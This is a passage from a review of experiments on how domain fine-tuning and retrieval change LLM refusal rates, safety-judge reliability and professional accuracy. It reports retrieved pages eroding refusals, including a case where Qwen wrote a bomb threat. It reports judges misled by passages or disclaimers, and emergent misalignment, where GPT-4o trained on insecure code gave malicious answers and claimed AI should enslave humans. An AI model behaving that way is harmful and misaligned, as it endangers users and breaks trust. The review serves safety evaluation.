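Simple retrieval was worse than letting an agent search for all three Qwen models, probably because an agent can choose not to search. But Nawal and colleagues found slightly more harm when the model fetched a page than when the page was already in the prompt. In their test, though, the user told the model to fetch a particular page, so the model did not have to decide whether to search.

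Zhan and colleagues then combined fine-tuning with retrieval by training some of the agents to answer harmless factual questions more accurately. One of their two training methods raised the Qwen-2.5-7B agent's rate on StrongREJECT from 27.3% to 36.3%, while the other lowered it to 20.0%, although both used the same training questions and improved accuracy by a similar amount. Their conclusion that this training made the agents more harmful is therefore true of only the first method. A company that trains its own search agent can't predict from the training data alone whether the agent will become more or less harmful.

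### What might cause the effect

Harmful information in the documents is one cause, since harm was highest when the answer was present, but it is not the only one. When Zhan and colleagues removed unsafe documents from the search results, the trained Qwen-2.5-7B agent still gave unsafe answers to 35.2% of the StrongREJECT instructions, down from 36.3%. Blocking unsafe search queries reduced the rate only to 31.1%.

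Yu and colleagues found that a single retrieved document produced most of the change in a Llama model. Adding more documents, or improving the search until it found three times as many relevant ones, made little further difference. They conclude that the mere presence of retrieved content makes models unsafe, but the results with random documents contradict this. Their agents also had different instructions from the plain models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the documents.

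Nawal and colleagues propose that relevant text activates related knowledge the model already has. In one case, Qwen-2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat until it received a page for fire wardens about evacuating a building and reporting incidents. It then wrote a detailed threat, although the page contained nothing resembling one. When the researchers masked the subject-specific words in such pages but kept the warnings, the model went back to refusing. This is good evidence that the subject matter triggers the effect, at least in susceptible models, but it doesn't explain why Qwen is so much more susceptible than Gemma.

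Another explanation is that developers mostly teach refusals with bare questions, while a retrieval prompt asks the model to summarise or answer from sources. An and colleagues suspect that this task shifts the model towards helpfulness and that relevant passages act as a signal that the subject is acceptable. Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to retrieve and answer compete with safety training. The instructions can't cause the unsafe behaviour on their own, because the same instructions with random documents produced very safe behaviour.

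The order of the instructions also affects the harm score. When Nawal and colleagues had the models fetch a page in response to a harmless instruction and made the harmful request only afterwards, the average score was 2.44, compared with 2.66 when the harmful request and the instruction to fetch came together. They suggest that a model that has begun acting on a harmful request is less likely to refuse it. But 2.44 is still well above the 1.80 without a page, so the order accounts for only part of the increase.

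### How far the safety judges agree

All of these experiments use models to judge the answers. The 85% agreement between judges in An and colleagues' study is not reassuring when the difference of interest is 9 percentage points. Errors are also unlikely to be equally common with and without documents, because a long answer that mixes history, warnings and practical detail is harder to label than a short refusal. The 0.3% figure for Llama-3-8B suggests that the judge rarely mistakes a refusal for harm, but it is little evidence of how well the judge handles actual answers.

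Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three judges using Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute's WildGuard scored 0.66. Google's ShieldGemma scored 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two. Averaged over everything, the three flagged similar shares of the answers, but they differed greatly by subject:

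| Category | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Drug-related crimes | 15.0% | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, but has no separate policy on fraud. A bank that relied on it would find almost no financial harm in answers that the other judges often flagged. The broad pattern across the four document conditions was similar with every judge, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the exact rates.

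Judge models differ in how well they match human labels. On 192 answers that Zhan and colleagues labelled by hand, Llama Guard 4 was right 78% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 89% and Claude Sonnet 4 94%. Their main results used GPT-OSS-20B. When Claude rescored the Qwen-2.5-7B agent's responses to StrongREJECT, the unsafe-response rate rose from 27.3% to 35.4%, a change about as large as the retrieval effect for Llama-3-8B in An and colleagues' study. In Nawal and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator almost as well as two annotators agreed with each other (kappas of 0.74 and 0.79).

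Retrieved documents can also mislead models that judge safety. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five judge models on harmful questions, and on answers to them, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages in the material to be judged. Adding the passages reversed about 11% of the verdicts on questions and 8% of those on answers. Of the reversals on questions, 72% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, as did 64% of those on answers in a sample of 150 that the researchers checked by hand. On questions, the passages tended to push verdicts towards "safe", whether or not the question was harmful.

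A company that passes the whole retrieval prompt to its safety filter may therefore miss harmful requests that the filter would catch if it saw them alone. An et al. avoided this problem by giving Llama Guard 2 only the question and the answer. She et al. tried telling the judges to ignore the retrieved passages, which reduced reversals in most cases. But for four of the five judges, a larger share of the remaining reversals on questions were mistakes.

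## Results for models that had little safety training to begin with

Most of the models in the experiments so far refused nearly all harmful requests before anyone adapted them, so the question was mainly how much safety they would lose. A clinic that starts from TinyLlama, or a bank that starts from an early Mistral model, needs to know whether domain data or retrieved documents can make the model refuse harmful requests that its developer never trained it to refuse. Only a few tests address this directly.

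### TinyLlama after medical, legal and financial training

TinyLlama 1B refused none of the 200 HarmBench requests before adaptation. Paramkusham trained it three times on each field's data, with a different seed each time, and repeated the test. This gave 600 answers per field:

| Training data | Non-refusal rate | Refusals detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0 of 200 |
| Medical | 0.970 | 18 of 600 |
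| Legal | 0.998 | 1 of 600 |
| Financial | 0.998 | 1 of 600 |

After training on 15,000 legal or financial examples, TinyLlama still refused almost nothing. We can't tell from these figures whether the training made it worse, because its non-refusal rate started at the maximum and couldn't rise (a ceiling effect). The rate would stay at 1.000 even if the model's answers to harmful requests went from useless to accurate.

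The ceiling also makes small falls hard to interpret. If a model never refuses, its score can only stay the same or fall, so anything that disturbs a few answers will look like an improvement. The fall after medical training is probably not chance, since training on the deliberately altered medical data gave almost the same average (0.968) with little variation between seeds. But the fall is only about 6 requests in 200, and it would be odd for a model to learn refusals from exam questions and research abstracts.

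Keyword scoring can't show where those refusals came from, and it counts an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal. The apostrophe error that distorted the Llama results hardly affected TinyLlama, but Paramkusham still warns against treating TinyLlama's near-maximum rates as confirmed harm. A judge that scored how much each answer helped could detect changes that the non-refusal rate misses.

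Added safety data made TinyLlama slightly safer. Paramkusham trained a separate LoRA add-on on 10,000 preferred answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies. With only this add-on attached, TinyLlama's non-refusal rate fell from 1.000 to 0.880. Most of the preferred answers are helpful replies rather than refusals, which may be why the same add-on made the well-protected Gemma-2 less safe.

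Combining safety data with domain training had a smaller effect on average. Mixing HH-RLHF answers into the domain data lowered the non-refusal rate by a further 0.053, and merging the safety add-on with the domain add-on lowered it by 0.041. The largest reduction was 0.135, or 27 more refusals per 200 requests. It came with the medical training mix, where safety answers made up 30% of the data, compared with about 7% in the legal and financial mixes. Even after that reduction, TinyLlama refused fewer than 20% of the requests.

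### Weak models with room to get worse

A model that refuses some harmful requests is more informative, because its compliance rate can rise or fall. Ministral-8B, which Mistral AI released in 2024, complied with 24.3% of the 288 harmful requests that Cao and colleagues used. The table compares it with the seven other models they tested. The figures after training are averages over three runs.

| Model | Before | After medical exam questions | After school maths | After Alpaca |
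|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 19.3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 28.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 25.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 20.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 65.7% |

Fine-tuning Ministral on medical exam questions barely changed its compliance rate, with individual runs between 22.6% and 28.1%. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, which pairs everyday instructions with written answers, nearly tripled the rate, so the medical result offers little reassurance to a hospital whose training data consist of written answers.

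Gemma-3-12B is the clearest case in which medical data alone reduced harmful compliance. It complied with 21 of the 288 requests before training and with 5 to 12 afterwards, depending on the run, and a second judge model gave the same rates for all three runs. The judges could also label an answer as a deflection or as incoherent, so the drop in compliance may not mean that the model refused more often. The internal signal associated with refusing, measured just before the answer began, separated harmful from harmless requests by 7–15% less than in the starting model. Gemma complied with only 7% of the requests before training, so its safety was not particularly weak to begin with.

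In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B gave unsafe responses 27% of the time at first and became considerably safer after fine-tuning on three of the four tasks. Harmless training data can therefore make a model safer, although none of the tasks was medical, legal or financial.

In Nakao and Takemoto's hospital-robot test, too, some published medical models became safer and others less safe, although they had plenty of room to improve. The Qwen and Gemma families averaged violation rates of 63% and 64%, and the Llama family's average was even higher.

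In that study, newer and larger open-weight models had substantially lower violation rates. A release date one standard deviation later was correlated with a violation rate about 13 points lower, and a size one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) was correlated with a rate about 10 points lower.

### Mistral and Zephyr with retrieved documents

The retrieval experiment by An and colleagues included three weaker models: two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Zephyr, which they describe as a fine-tuned Mistral with its safety training removed. These are their unsafe-response rates, with Llama-3-8B for comparison:

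| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document | All questions with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

The last column combines the two document conditions with the same weights as before, 94.7% and 5.3%:

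Mistral v0.3: 0.947 × 35.0% + 0.053 × 73.9% ≈ 37%

Zephyr: 0.947 × 36.7% + 0.053 × 76.9% ≈ 39%

The absolute change in unsafe answers is a better guide than the relative change to how much extra harm a deployed system might do. Relative changes make the models with little safety training look less affected than they were. Across the 5,592 questions, Mistral v0.3 gave about 930 more unsafe answers with documents than without, and Llama-3-8B gave about 500 more, even though Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose about thirtyfold and Mistral's did not quite double.

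Adding retrieval hardly changed Zephyr's overall rate of unsafe answers. A company could truthfully report that retrieval had not made Zephyr less safe, but the system would still give unsafe answers to almost four in ten harmful questions, about four times Llama-3-8B's rate even after Llama's large increase.

Zephyr's slight fall with safe documents, from 38.5% to 36.7%, is not good evidence of a benefit. The first figure covers all the questions, while the second leaves out those for which the search found an unsafe passage. Most of the unsafe passages concerned malware, and Zephyr may have answered those questions badly without documents too. If it had given unsafe answers to 70% of them, its original rate on the remaining questions would have been

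(38.5% − 0.053 × 70%) / 0.947 = 36.7%

In that case, safe documents would have made no difference. The 70% is hypothetical, but it illustrates how easily the choice of questions could produce the apparent improvement.

Documents can make a model's answers more harmful even if it rarely refused to begin with, because they can supply information as well as reduce refusals. With unsafe documents, Zephyr's rate was 76.9%, though some of the difference may again come from the malware questions. Other weakly safety-tuned models do not necessarily level off as Zephyr did. In Zhan and colleagues' search experiments, Qwen-2.5-3B's already high rate more than doubled when the system always added documents.

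### When irrelevant documents help a weak model

The best evidence that retrieval can make a weak model safer comes from Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests with random documents. Without documents, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B gave away harmful information more often than the other models, about 26% of the time, but with random articles they did so 2% of the time or less.

A narrow professional collection could protect a weak model in the same way against requests unrelated to the deployer's field, but it would not help with requests that the collection can answer. Ministral's harmful answers about suicide and self-harm increased noticeably when the document contained the answer, which is a concern for hospitals.

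The judges may also have missed some of the harm. When Ministral was asked about spreading misinformation, it described the techniques in detail but added that the information was for educational purposes only. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that the judges did not flag some answers that had this kind of disclaimer but still gave the requested information.

The older Mistral models may benefit less from irrelevant documents, because they often don't follow the instruction to use only the documents provided. When An and colleagues paired harmless questions with random passages, both Mistral versions and Zephyr still answered about 12% correctly. The experiment did not include harmful questions with random passages, so we don't know how often these models would have answered those from their training.

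### Does the safest starting model stay the safest?

Large differences between starting models usually remain after adaptation. An and colleagues tested eleven models with and without documents, and the two safety rankings have a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Mistral v0.2, Mistral v0.3 and Zephyr were the three least safe models in both rankings, in the same order. But models can keep the same order while the gaps between them change a lot. The gap between Mistral v0.3 and Zephyr shrank from 18 points to less than 2.

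Fine-tuning often preserved the models' safety ranking too. Gemma-2 refused the most requests and TinyLlama the fewest in all three fields that Paramkusham tested. In the Japanese medical-ethics test by Liu and colleagues, the larger Qwen3 model was safer than the smaller one. The medical model built from the larger one was also safer than its smaller counterpart, although the gap in scores narrowed from 0.80 to 0.35.

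This is mainly because training on professional data often changes the rate by only a few points. A change that small can't reverse a gap of 20 or 90 points but can easily reverse a gap of 1 or 2.

Some changes are much larger, though. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B tied for the safest starting model, but after training on Alpaca, only Ministral was less safe. After training on school maths, OLMo-2-13B was less safe than Ministral. Retrieval changed Qwen-2.5-7B's safety ranking in a similar way. A deployer can use an ordinary safety test to rule out very weak models, but still needs to test the adapted system.

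The choice of test also affects which models look weak. Mistral-7B v0.3 gave unsafe answers to a fifth of the questions from An and colleagues, but it refused 95% of the unsafe XSTest prompts that Yu and colleagues used. One of the web-search agents built on it refused only 47% of their SafeArena tasks, almost the same as the 46% for a plain Mistral with its refusals deliberately removed.

Kim and Kim (2026) report a similar gap for a single fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in *Refuse without Refusal*. The model complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, but 25% of those in HarmBench, which they use as a harder test of jailbreak resistance.

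### Tests that are still missing

The evidence on fine-tuning is especially limited in law and finance. TinyLlama is the only clearly weak model here fine-tuned on legal or financial data under controlled conditions, and its non-refusal rate was already at the maximum before fine-tuning. The medical result for Ministral is more useful, but it covers only exam questions.

Two other experiments started from models with little safety training, but neither shows whether ordinary fine-tuning makes such models safer. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons before answering and complied with 44% of the harmful requests. After training on everyday instructions or code, it almost stopped writing out its reasoning, so the researchers could not fairly compare its answers before and after. Kim and Kim started from pretrained models but included 256 safety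 examples in every training mix, so their results can't show what ordinary data would have done alone.

The retrieval experiments with weak models used Wikipedia or the open web, not a hospital's guidelines or a bank's procedures. Yu and colleagues used versions of four open-weight models with the refusals removed, which were nearly ideal for a direct test of retrieval. The altered Qwen model refused only 6% of unsafe XSTest prompts. But Yu and colleagues tested these versions only without retrieval, so we don't know whether retrieved documents would have made them refuse more often.

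## Tests of whether professional advice becomes more accurate

Fine-tuning and retrieval generally work better against wrong advice than against harmful requests, as expected, since most of the arguments for them concern accuracy. Retrieval can cut errors sharply when the search finds the answer in the document collection. Otherwise it often doesn't help, and sometimes it makes the answers worse.

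### One model in four versions

In the most direct comparison, a Mayo Clinic team tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash unmodified, with fine-tuning, with retrieval, and with both (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*). The team used 450 questions and answers about recovering from surgery for fine-tuning, and about 360 pages of patient-education material for retrieval. Three clinicians marked each answer right or wrong without being told which version it came from, and the majority decided.

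| Version | Correct answers to 120 questions about recovery | Off-topic questions declined, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 102 (85.0%) | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 109 (90.8%) | 30 |
| With retrieval | 110 (91.7%) | 27 |
| Both | 116 (96.7%) | 30 |

Fine-tuning alone and retrieval alone helped by almost the same amount, and neither gain was statistically significant. Only the combination clearly beat the plain model, with 4 wrong answers instead of 18.

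The design favoured the adapted versions. The reference answers came from the same source material as the training examples and the document collection. Twenty of the 120 questions described emergencies, and the researchers had used those same questions to choose their settings. The adapted versions also had instructions for emergencies, which the plain model lacked, so part of the gain came from those instructions rather than better medical knowledge.

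The paper's headline figure, a rise from 68% to 97.3% over all 150 questions, is even less informative. Of the 44 additional correct responses, 30 were refusals of off-topic questions, which nobody had told the plain model to refuse. Refusing a question unrelated to surgery is also weak evidence of how the system would respond to a harmful request about painkillers.

### When the answer is in the guideline

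Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval alone in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 questions from the German clinical guideline on mouth cancer and gave them to five models, with and without the five most relevant passages. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations, defined as claims that contradict the guideline or established knowledge, or that invent specifics.

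| Model | Answers with a hallucination, no guideline | With guideline | Change in accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | +0.94 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | +0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | +0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | +0.30 |

On average across the models, hallucinations fell from 42% of answers to 4%. Accuracy rose most in the three weaker models, while the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 could be due to chance.

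The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Three surgeons also scored the answers. Their scoring was meant to be blind, but when asked to guess which answers had used the guideline, they were right 98.5% of the time. In an earlier round, the same surgeons found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, while the judge found them in 36%. The surgeons also found hallucinations more often in a GPT-5 system with the guideline (7.3%) than in three of the four open-weight models without it. The judge's scores agreed well with the surgeons' second round, and the researchers prefer the judge's scores. But a tenfold or greater difference between two counts suggests that nobody should quote the 42% as a general error rate.

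Blinding may have failed in the Mayo Clinic study too. The plain model's answers averaged 562 words, while those from the adapted versions averaged 105 to 145, so a clinician could easily have told them apart.

Vollmer and colleagues' questions also suit retrieval unusually well. Of the 50, 39 ask for a specific fact or the strength of a recommendation, which a model can hardly work out without the text. The questions are a fair test for a hospital that wants a guideline assistant, but a much less fair one for a hospital that wants help with diagnosis.

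*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 35 clinical studies. Retrieval helped most when the document collection was authoritative and narrow. With retrieval from a single European heart guideline, ChatGPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 92.1% and DeepSeek R1's from 78.9% to 94.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better without retrieval in a test on 2,000 hospital cases, where the retrieval collection was 30 million PubMed abstracts.

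The review also concludes that reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 gain little or nothing from retrieval, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek R1's 16-point gain from the heart guideline. How well the documents fit the questions probably matters more than the type of model. Patel and colleagues rated 25 of the 35 studies at high risk of bias and only one at low risk, mostly because few had tested their systems on data from elsewhere. One stroke system's accuracy fell from 99.0% at its own hospital to 79.1% at another.

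### Search, selection and use of the evidence

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) studied what goes wrong when models retrieve from a much larger collection, with more than 50 million articles and passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and guidelines. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 100 real patient questions and 100 exam-style cases, with and without the top 16 retrieved passages. Eighteen doctors and medical students then checked each stage against a list of facts an adequate answer needs.

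The first failure was in the search. Only 22% of the passages it returned contained any of the necessary facts, and for 31% of the questions none did. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, it returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. Searching by similar wording or subject works poorly in medicine, where the deciding evidence may concern a condition the question doesn't mention.

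Fewer than half of the retrieved passages the models cited were relevant, and Llama cited only 27% of the relevant passages in its prompt. About a third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage. The researchers searched for a sample of these references and could not confirm the existence of 77% of them.

Even a real citation could mislead. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. A doctor who saw the reference but did not open it would have trusted the answer more than it deserved.

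With retrieval, the number of GPT-4o answers free of factual errors fell from 136 to 124 out of 200. Llama's fell from 79 to 77, too small a change to mean much. The answers also left more out. Llama's completeness score dropped from 47% to 39% on necessary facts that the search had missed, so the retrieved documents seem to have displaced facts the model would otherwise have mentioned.

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the first two steps. They had the model draft an answer and used the draft as the search query, and they trained a filter on the experts' labels to remove irrelevant passages. These are the average accuracies on five sets of medical exam questions:

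| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
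| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy in six of the nine models. Repaired retrieval was more accurate than ordinary retrieval in all nine, but the two strongest models still did slightly better without any documents. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, gained the most, but with repaired retrieval it was still much less accurate than Llama-3.1-70B without retrieval. A clinic using the 8B model would therefore gain more accuracy by switching to the 70B model, if it can run it, than by perfecting retrieval.

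Few studies grade how dangerous the errors are, but Kim and colleagues did so for 40 real dermatology cases. The model's first three suggestions included an appropriate diagnosis in 72.5% of cases without retrieval and 85% with the repaired version. But the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases under every set-up. Forty cases are too few to rule out a modest reduction in these misses, but the results show why a hospital should count dangerous misses separately from average accuracy.

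### Fine-tuning or retrieval for a small model

Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, compared the two techniques using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version of it. A small clinic could run either model on its own hardware. Each model answered 1,273 US medical licensing-exam questions, with and without passages retrieved from the explanations in a different exam dataset.

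| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training raised accuracy by almost 7 points, and retrieval made no significant difference to either model. Retrieval did change many individual answers, but the net effect was small. It corrected 156 of Gemma's answers and made 145 others wrong. For MedGemma, it corrected 124 and made 148 wrong.

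Buskila advises builders of small medical systems to prioritize a medical model over a search system, but one exam and one document collection are too little evidence for that advice. *RAG-X* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and retrieval improved their results in nearly every comparison. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested four medical models, including MedGemma 4B. Their average accuracy stayed at 67% with ordinary retrieval but rose to 75% with a system that searched and reasoned in several steps. MedGemma 4B rose from 56% to 66%, so a small model can use documents if the system handles more of the searching and reasoning.

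Rare cases that fall outside clinical guidelines show the largest gains. These are some of the scores in *When Cases Get Rare* (2026):

| Model | No retrieval | One report found by keyword search | Ideal report supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 64.9 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3-Med42-70B | 42.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |
| OpenBioLLM-Llama 3-70B | 37.6 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
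| MedGemma 27B | 37.1 | 59.0 | 78.7 |

A strong model such as GPT-5.2 gained as much as the weaker ones, probably because none of them had learned much about such cases. The gap between the last two columns is the accuracy lost to imperfect search. The three medical models scored below the general-purpose Llama 3.3 in every column, but two of them are based on the older Llama 3, so the comparison isn't quite a fair test of medical training.

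Other comparisons give reason to doubt that medical training reliably improves accuracy. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the models they came from. On questions about clinical notes, the medical version was significantly worse in 56.7% of comparisons and better in 26.7%. In Shen and colleagues' stress test, the medical version of Qwen3-8B also gave fewer correct answers than the original.

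Doctors may still prefer a specialised product. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Jena, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from the clinical tool OpenEvidence with those of three general-purpose models. OpenEvidence won more often than it lost on every measure, including accuracy, by margins of 25 to 39 percentage points. However, the 620 questions in the main analysis came from OpenEvidence's own users, and physicians' preferences between two answers don't show how often either tool is wrong.

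### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 preregistered questions to test sellers' claims about legal research tools that use retrieval, such as LexisNexis's advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The paper counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer stated something false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

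In legal search, a passage can match the question closely and still be the wrong law, because it comes from another state or a later court has overruled it. In one example, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Casey* after the Supreme Court had overturned that decision.

These results are for products from 2024. *VLAIR* (2025), a report from Vals, a US company that evaluates AI systems, gives higher figures for newer products. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 US legal research questions without knowing the source of each answer. Three specialised legal tools scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On an overall score that also covered citations and presentation, the AI products scored 74–78% and a group of lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

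ChatGPT searches the web by default, so this test compared legal databases with the open web, rather than retrieval with no retrieval. The databases improved citations by 6 points on average but did not improve accuracy. Questions involving more than one jurisdiction scored 14 points lower.

The test also cannot show that the products Magesh and colleagues examined have improved. Vals let vendors withdraw before publication, and a vendor with a poor score had good reason to. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that key companies did not take part and that at least one major vendor kept its results private.

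Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight systems from four models and two search methods. They asked 149 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and 168 about a national civil code in French. The table shows the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

| Model | GDPR, keyword search | GDPR, search by meaning | Civil code, keyword search | Civil code, search by meaning |
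|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the worst model in three of the four columns, which fits the medical evidence that retrieval doesn't bring a small model up to the level of a strong one. But GPT-5 had the best result in the table with one search method and did worse than the older Mixtral with the other, so a law firm has to test the model and the search method together. Every system used retrieval, so the study can't show how much retrieval helped.

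Das and colleagues also tried to separate claims that the evidence contradicts, which are the more serious errors, from claims that merely lack support. Their figures can't all be right, because contradicted claims are a subset of hallucinated claims, yet 5 of the 16 results show a higher rate of contradicted claims than of hallucinated claims overall.

Results can look much worse in tests on lawyers' own work. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders asked Google's NotebookLM 100 questions, which it could answer by drawing on a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including invented citations, missed legal nuance and irrelevant material. That figure also includes incomplete or long-winded answers, so it isn't comparable with a hallucination rate.

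Newer general-purpose models alone have not solved the problem of invented citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate did not consistently fall. It also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker's growth partly reflects wider use and closer checking, so it is not evidence that the tools are getting worse.

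### Investment advice

Financial advice can be factually accurate and still be bad for the client. Advisers must recommend investments that suit both a client's willingness to take risks and their capacity to bear losses, which depends on savings, time horizon and need for cash. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models base their recommendations almost entirely on willingness. A model could therefore recommend a portfolio full of shares to a client who says she enjoys risk but needs the money for a house next year.

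*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that models adjust to a client's age, wealth and experience, but to differing degrees. A bank that switches models could therefore change the advice its customers get, even if it keeps everything else the same.

Ordinary retrieval seems unlikely to fix this. It can supply facts such as the early-withdrawal penalty on a deposit, but in these tests the prompt already contains the facts about the client, and the model gives them too little weight. Fine-tuning on well-reasoned recommendations might work better, though *One Size Fits None* leaves the effects of fine-tuning and extra tools as open questions.

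### How answers can improve while refusals get worse

Accuracy tests and refusal tests use different questions, so a system can improve on one and decline on the other. Extra knowledge can also make harmful compliance worse even if the model refuses exactly as often as before. The number of harmful requests that get useful help is

requests × share answered × share of those answers that are correct

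Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful questions about drugs, and half of those answers are correct. If medical training raises the correct share to 80% and leaves refusals alone, the useful harmful answers go from

100 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 10

to

100 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 16

The non-refusal rate stays at 20% throughout. If the training also weakens refusals, as it did in many of the controlled experiments, the two effects multiply.

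Choosing settings for accuracy can make harmful output more likely, as the higher learning rate did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. However, one of Zhan and colleagues' training methods made a search agent both more accurate and less harmful.

Scoring rules can also reward the wrong behaviour. When ChatGPT could not find a particular case or statute in the Vals test, it often said so and then answered from its own knowledge, which earned it partial credit. Some models did the same with harmful questions in the retrieval experiments. Lawyers may find this behaviour useful, but training a system towards it also weakens the instruction to answer only from the documents.

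## Experiments with flawed, poisoned and private data

Most of the experiments so far used accurate, harmless training data and documents. A company's real material may also contain bad advice, customers' personal details or text that an attacker planted.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Training a model on bad answers in one field can make it give malicious answers in others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. They then asked it everyday questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a selected set were harmful or malicious, compared with none from the original model. Its answers included illegal advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

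Emergent misalignment is a different problem from lost refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused plainly harmful requests. Models that the researchers had trained to stop refusing complied with such requests but did not give malicious answers to ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment is therefore closer to an extreme form of wrong advice, and a bank that tested only refusals could miss it.

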